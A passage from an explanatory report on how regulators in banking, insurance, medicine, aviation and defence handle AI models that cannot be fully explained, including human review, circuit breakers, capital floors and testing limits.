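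Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, required people to make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but people liked them least. A company that chose its software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the safest designs.

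*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. The small gains with the standard model in the *JAMA* trial are consistent with this. The results with the biased model suggest that doctors shouldn't rely on such explanations to detect a faulty system.

### What this means for human review

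Several laws, including the GDPR and Colorado's new law, rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems will require deployers' staff to be able to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on the output. The experiments suggest that giving a reviewer the model's recommendation and its reasons is not enough.

Reviewers also see an unusual mix of cases, because people are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong. If the model was wrong in half of the appeals, an explanation that made reviewers agree with it in an extra 10% of cases, whether the model was right or wrong, would not reduce their errors overall. If the model was wrong more often, the explanation would increase their errors. An average gain in an ordinary experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an appeal process works.

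Suppose the nurse asks the bank to review her refusal. The reviewer can check her file to see whether she made two late payments, but can't tell from a list of reasons whether the model gave them too much weight. It would be safer for the reviewer to read the application and record a decision before seeing the model's answer. The bank could then show the reasons alongside the documents behind them, and ask the reviewer to explain any disagreement with the model.

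The bank could also test its reviewers by occasionally adding files it knows the model got wrong and counting how many errors they catch. Counting how often they overrule the model would not be enough, since a reviewer who did so at random would look independent. Such tests take time, as does having reviewers start from the application instead of only approving a recommendation, so a bank that introduced the model to save staff time has a reason to skip both.

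## What do regulators accept in mission-critical uses when a model cannot be explained?

People often miss a model's mistakes even when they see an explanation, so regulators need other protections for models that nobody can fully explain. Most regulators accept such models for some critical uses, provided the organisation tests them, limits what they do and can switch them off. Financial supervisors have written the most about when to allow these models.

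### Why bank rules ask most of the least explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability by name, but it was implicit in the rest. Regulators expected directors to understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers to write down its theory and logic, and validators to judge whether its design made sense. A bank can meet all of these expectations for a points-based score, but it can't fully meet any of them for a deep neural network.

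The rules also become stricter as a model's risk rating rises. Banks rate a model on the importance of its use, its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs and its effect on customers. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority lists poor explainability as one cause of complexity, so a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher rating.

It makes sense to worry most about models that are both important and hard to explain. But the rules require banks to explain these models more fully, which they may be unable to do, even though a different control might reduce the risk.

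Supervisors disagree most openly about models that banks buy from suppliers. In a 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because another company had supplied it. The US guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on comparing these models with others and on changing the inputs to see how the output moved. Japan accepts validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a model is not fit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, this would exclude every large language model.

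### A waiver for models that perform much better

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise, which they present as their own view, not BIS policy. Supervisors would start by requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Developers would have to compare the two both on ordinary data and in several scenarios with very different inputs.

The proposal also includes a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The argument is that a strict ban would stop banks and insurers from using tools that manage risk and serve customers better.

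The imaginary bank would have a mixed case. Its machine-learned model did slightly better than its old points score on the loans from 2024, and with tens of thousands of loans the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But the evidence covers only that year, and nobody has tested the model in a recession. A supervisor could reasonably reply that the improvement is clear for 2024, but that nobody knows whether it would hold in the conditions where a bad model would do the most damage.

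There is also no accepted measure of how good an explanation is, so it is unclear how a supervisor would decide that a shortfall in explainability was "limited". Decisions would depend on the judgement of individual supervisors, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues concede that authorities will need to train their staff to assess what banks submit.

### What the safeguards can and can't do

A bank with a waiver would have to test the model's stability frequently, with outsiders running some of the tests. These check whether the model gives the same result when run twice on the same application, and similar results when conditions change slightly. The tests are useful for language models, whose answers can vary. They are less informative about the bank's decision trees, which would put the nurse's risk of default at 9.4% every time, even if that figure were wrong.

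Continuous monitoring, better control of the data and human oversight would also have to compensate for the missing explanation. Human oversight works best if reviewers decide before seeing the model's answer, which they can do for a loan file but not for millions of card payments a day.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which automatically stop a model in extreme or unexpected conditions. A breaker prevents further losses but can't recover losses on loans already made. Suppose the bank grants 5,000 loans a month and a recession raises the default rate on new loans from 3.4% to 7.4%. If a jump in missed payments trips the breaker after three months, the bank will already have made 15,000 loans, and about 600 more of them will default than at the old rate.

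The bank also needs a fallback. If it has retired its points score and lost the staff who maintained it, stopping the model means stopping lending, and managers will hesitate to do that when the signs of a problem are ambiguous.

### Extra capital in place of understanding

Supervisors have more reason to be strict when a bank uses a model to calculate its regulatory capital, because a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold less capital. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a bank's estimates gave no confidence if they came from a "black box" that the bank's own staff did not understand well. Capital rules also require estimates to be plausible and intuitive, but Dutch regulators have pointed out that AI can produce unintuitive estimates that are more accurate than traditional ones.

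Banning complex models for calculating capital requirements would give banks less reason to develop better ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks and loans, or applying a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the current international rules, this floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Once fully phased in, it will keep a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

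Suppose the standard method requires €60 million of capital for all of the imaginary bank's lending, and its complex model gives €36 million. The 72.5% floor raises this to €43.5 million. If the supervisor set a 90% floor for models that are hard to explain, the bank would need €54 million. Using the model would still lower its capital requirement by €6 million, compared with €16.5 million under the ordinary floor.

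A floor works even if nobody understands the model, which makes it one of the more dependable safeguards. It protects the bank's depositors and creditors, but not an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

### Insurance supervisors and Canada

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published guidance on AI in July 2025. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the association wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where a system materially affects customers or an insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. It could also deploy a complex system with tools such as SHAP and LIME, while recognising the limitations of those tools.

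If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, the guidance suggests considering a simpler model. For highly complex systems that cannot reach the desired explainability, it recommends documented controls such as human oversight and stricter data management. A system that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person. An insurer with a risky, complex system could cite this guidance either for replacing it or for keeping it under human oversight, so the outcome depends largely on the insurance supervisor.

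In one of the association's sample explanations, a driver learns that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. This is easy to read, but the percentages look more exact than they are. Percentages calculated with SHAP would change if the insurer compared her with a different group of drivers.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, has questioned whether there is a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. In a 2023 report cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute observed that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. Where they don't, a bank that is allowed to use an unexplainable model gives up an explanation without getting better predictions.

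A case collected by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, supports the Canadian view. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for trading and expected it to outperform its existing model. The new model didn't do so consistently, its training data didn't represent live data well, and its complexity made it harder to evaluate. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. This is only one trading model, though, and on loan data the newest complex models have been outperforming interpretable ones.

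OSFI has not banned complex models either. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, tells institutions to consider how explainable a model must be and whether a "black box" needs alternative controls. Institutions can limit the model's use, monitor it more closely, make its estimates more conservative or set aside capital for losses. They should also keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, which would solve the imaginary bank's problem with its circuit breaker.

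The guideline allows an institution to approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. The second option is lenient, because those people can include the developers and the business unit that wants the model. Independent reviewers and the approver still have to examine the model, so the protection depends on their willingness to reject it. OSFI added guidance on explainability after institutions asked for more, but it lets them set their own requirements according to a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers.

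The FSB has taken a similar approach internationally. In June 2026, it consulted on a menu of 12 sound practices for financial institutions (FSB, 2026). Freas and colleagues summarise the explainability practice as using explainable AI where appropriate or otherwise adding compensating controls. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, asked the FSB to clarify that practice because advanced models are inherently complex and opaque. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the FSB published the guidance in October. The practices were non-binding in the consultation version, but Freas and colleagues expect them to influence supervisors.

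### The American guidance of April 2026

US regulators loosened their expectations in April 2026, when they replaced their 2011 rules on model risk with new guidance, SR 26-2. Where assessing the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance lets validators measure the model's interpretability or compare it with other models. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

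This gives a bank a realistic way to validate a model with hundreds of inputs and leaves the bank free to decide how much interpretability is enough. The previous guidance was more specific for some banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and issued SR 26-2 jointly with the Federal Reserve, had a handbook that called for a decision on whether a model's explainability was appropriate for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that handbook, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

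SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The regulators tell banks to apply their general risk management to both. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the 2011 rules fitted language models badly but criticises the regulators for putting nothing in their place. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems.

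In June 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Later that month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

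The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and fraud detectors as well as more advanced systems. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, and lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at.

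The framework suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based program that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). This weakens the circularity in the older rules, because a complex model doesn't get a high rating just for being complex.

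Under the OCC's supervisory framework, explainability is still one of the factors a bank could consider, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework distinguishes people who approve each output before the bank uses it from people who watch the system and can intervene. It also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. But it creates no new requirements, so an American bank that uses a language model for lending still has no federal standard for how well it must be able to explain the model.

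### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require an AI medical device to be explainable. The manufacturer must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology.

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain a device's purpose, inputs and outputs, how they developed the model, where the data came from and how people will use the result. It also asks them to report performance for relevant groups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and to state the device's known limitations. The draft includes a sample model card for informing users. None of this requires the manufacturer to explain why the model flagged a particular scan.

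The FDA has also dealt with what counts as a change to an AI model, a question that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues leave open for banks. A manufacturer can submit a plan that sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A bank supervisor could do the same for retraining a loan model.

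For some software, the law accepts explanation in place of testing. Under a 2016 law, certain programs that advise doctors are not medical devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't use this exemption. The exemption assumes that doctors who can see the reasons for a recommendation will catch its mistakes. This seems optimistic, since explanations barely helped clinicians resist a biased model in the *JAMA* trial.

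A separate rule, HTI-1, covers health record systems. The US health department published it in January 2024. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified record software to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis risk score. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, its training data, its tests for validity and fairness, and its maintenance schedule. The rule sets no minimum performance, so a developer can comply even if the tool performs poorly.

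In December 2025, the department proposed dropping these model card requirements as part of a broad effort to reduce regulation of health software. If it does drop them, a hospital can still ask for the information in its contract. Large hospitals have the staff and bargaining power to do this, but a rural clinic may not. Losing the model card would matter most for tools that the FDA doesn't review, because it may be the only account of how they were tested.

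### Aviation

Developers of conventional aircraft software must trace each requirement to the code that implements it. This is impossible for a neural network, because no particular set of its parameters corresponds to "detect the runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what could replace this tracing. Its March 2024 concept paper gives non-binding guidance on systems that assist people or work with them. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal material on trustworthy AI.

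The concept paper defines explainability by what the user needs. An explanation should be understandable, reliable and relevant, and should come at the right time with the right amount of detail. EASA separates explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers during operations from those for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. An investigator may want recorded data from every stage of a calculation. A pilot who asks why a system recommends diverting to another airport may only need to know that a storm is approaching the original destination.

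The amount of explanation required grows with the system's role. EASA distinguishes between systems that assist a person, systems that work alongside a person, and more advanced automation. A tool that only highlights other aircraft on a display needs little explanation beyond good interface design. A system that recommends an action or shares decisions with the crew has to give them more explanation, and the developer should consider the situation and the user's expertise.

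Sometimes pilots should get almost no explanation during the flight. Existing collision avoidance systems issue instructions to climb or descend without giving reasons, and pilots train to respond within seconds. Reading an explanation would use up the time they need to act.

EASA also assumes that engineers may not be able to explain fully enough how a model works. In that case, it asks for evidence of the quality of the data and training, and of how well the model handles inputs it has not seen. The developer defines the conditions in which the system may operate, such as the range of weather and lighting, and monitors whether it stays within them. A backup system or an independent check on the output can reduce the remaining risk.

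### Defence

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

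These requirements apply to the interface. An operator could know that a drone is searching for vehicles, that it has found one and how to call off the attack, but not why its software classified a tractor as a tank. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to these weapons, go a little further. They call for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit, but they don't specify how much understanding is appropriate.

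The directive relies more on testing and limits. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from the operator. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

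Limits on a weapon's operating time and area, like the capital floor in banking, reduce the harm from a mistake without anyone having to understand the mistake. Realistic testing is harder to rely on because the enemy chooses the conditions, has reason to disguise vehicles in ways the developers did not anticipate, and won't help anyone collect data on the results. The people a weapon harms by mistake also have no right to an explanation comparable to a rejected borrower's.

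### How the sectors compare

| Sector | What the organisation explains | To whom | What may stand in for a full explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | The model's design, limits and performance | Validators, managers and supervisors; credit applicants get reasons under separate laws | Comparison with other models, monitoring, human oversight, limits on use, extra capital |
| Insurance | Results that materially affect customers or solvency | Supervisors and auditors in detail, policyholders more simply | A simpler model, data controls, human oversight, safe failure |
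| Medical devices (US) | Purpose, data, limits and performance, including by group | The FDA; doctors and patients through the labelling | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, an approved plan for changes |
| Aviation (EU) | How the system produces its results, in detail suited to the user and the moment | Engineers, certifiers and investigators; pilots and controllers | Evidence on data and training, limits on operating conditions, monitoring, backup systems |
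| Autonomous weapons (US) | The system's status and controls | Trained operators; reviewing officials get test evidence | Realistic tests, training, senior review, limits on time and area, deactivation |

### When testing can replace explanation

The case for relying on tests is strongest when outcomes are frequent, quick and easy to measure. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank whose AI system monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. The system now produces 75% of the bank's rules against card fraud, and it helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in six months. Customers usually notice a fraudulent payment soon, so the bank learns quickly whether a rule works, and it can unblock a genuine payment within minutes.

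Even this bank relies on more than results, because people review the rules the system proposes before the bank uses them. Nobody has to understand how the system found a pattern, because the rule that blocks a payment is separate from the system that suggested it. A lender could similarly let a complex model suggest changes to a points score, an approach close to one of the options in the insurance supervisors' guidance.

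Loans give slower and poorer feedback. A bank can count the borrowers who default, but it has no repayment records for the people it refused, so its tests can't measure how many of them would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This would cost money, but it would provide evidence about wrongful refusals that no explanation method can supply.

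Rare failures are even harder to test for. If a system fails with probability *p* in each hour of use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* hours is about e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% after about 3/*p* hours, so a tester needs that many hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this would take about 3 billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

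An independent check makes it easier to show that the system is safe enough. Suppose a simple monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous outputs. The neural network then only has to fail less than once in a million hours, which engineers could show by flying the same thousand aircraft for about four months. The calculation works only if the monitor doesn't tend to miss the cases in which the network fails. Engineers have a better chance of establishing that if they can read the monitor's rules, so this approach needs the monitor to be understandable, though not the neural network.

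Tests also lose value when conditions change. The imaginary bank's results from 2024 are weak evidence of how its model would rank borrowers if unemployment doubled. An explanation might give an early warning, for example by showing that the model relies heavily on savings that people built up during the pandemic. If that finding came from a post-hoc method, the bank would have to check it, because these methods are unreliable. With a points score, a loan officer could see directly how many points savings earn. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose comparing very different scenarios, which would also help if the bank thinks of the right ones.

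Testing helps least in a dispute over one person's case. A model that is right 92% of the time could still be wrong about a nurse whose application it refused, and neither she nor a judge can tell from the average whether it was. Running the model again with corrected information would test her case directly, but might not identify the main reason for the refusal.

A supervisor's waiver would not solve the bank's problem. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and US credit law requires the bank to give its principal reasons for refusing credit, whatever model it uses. A lender that can show its model predicts well but can't establish those reasons might still use it to monitor existing loans or look for weaknesses in its points score. It would then use the score alone to decide each application.
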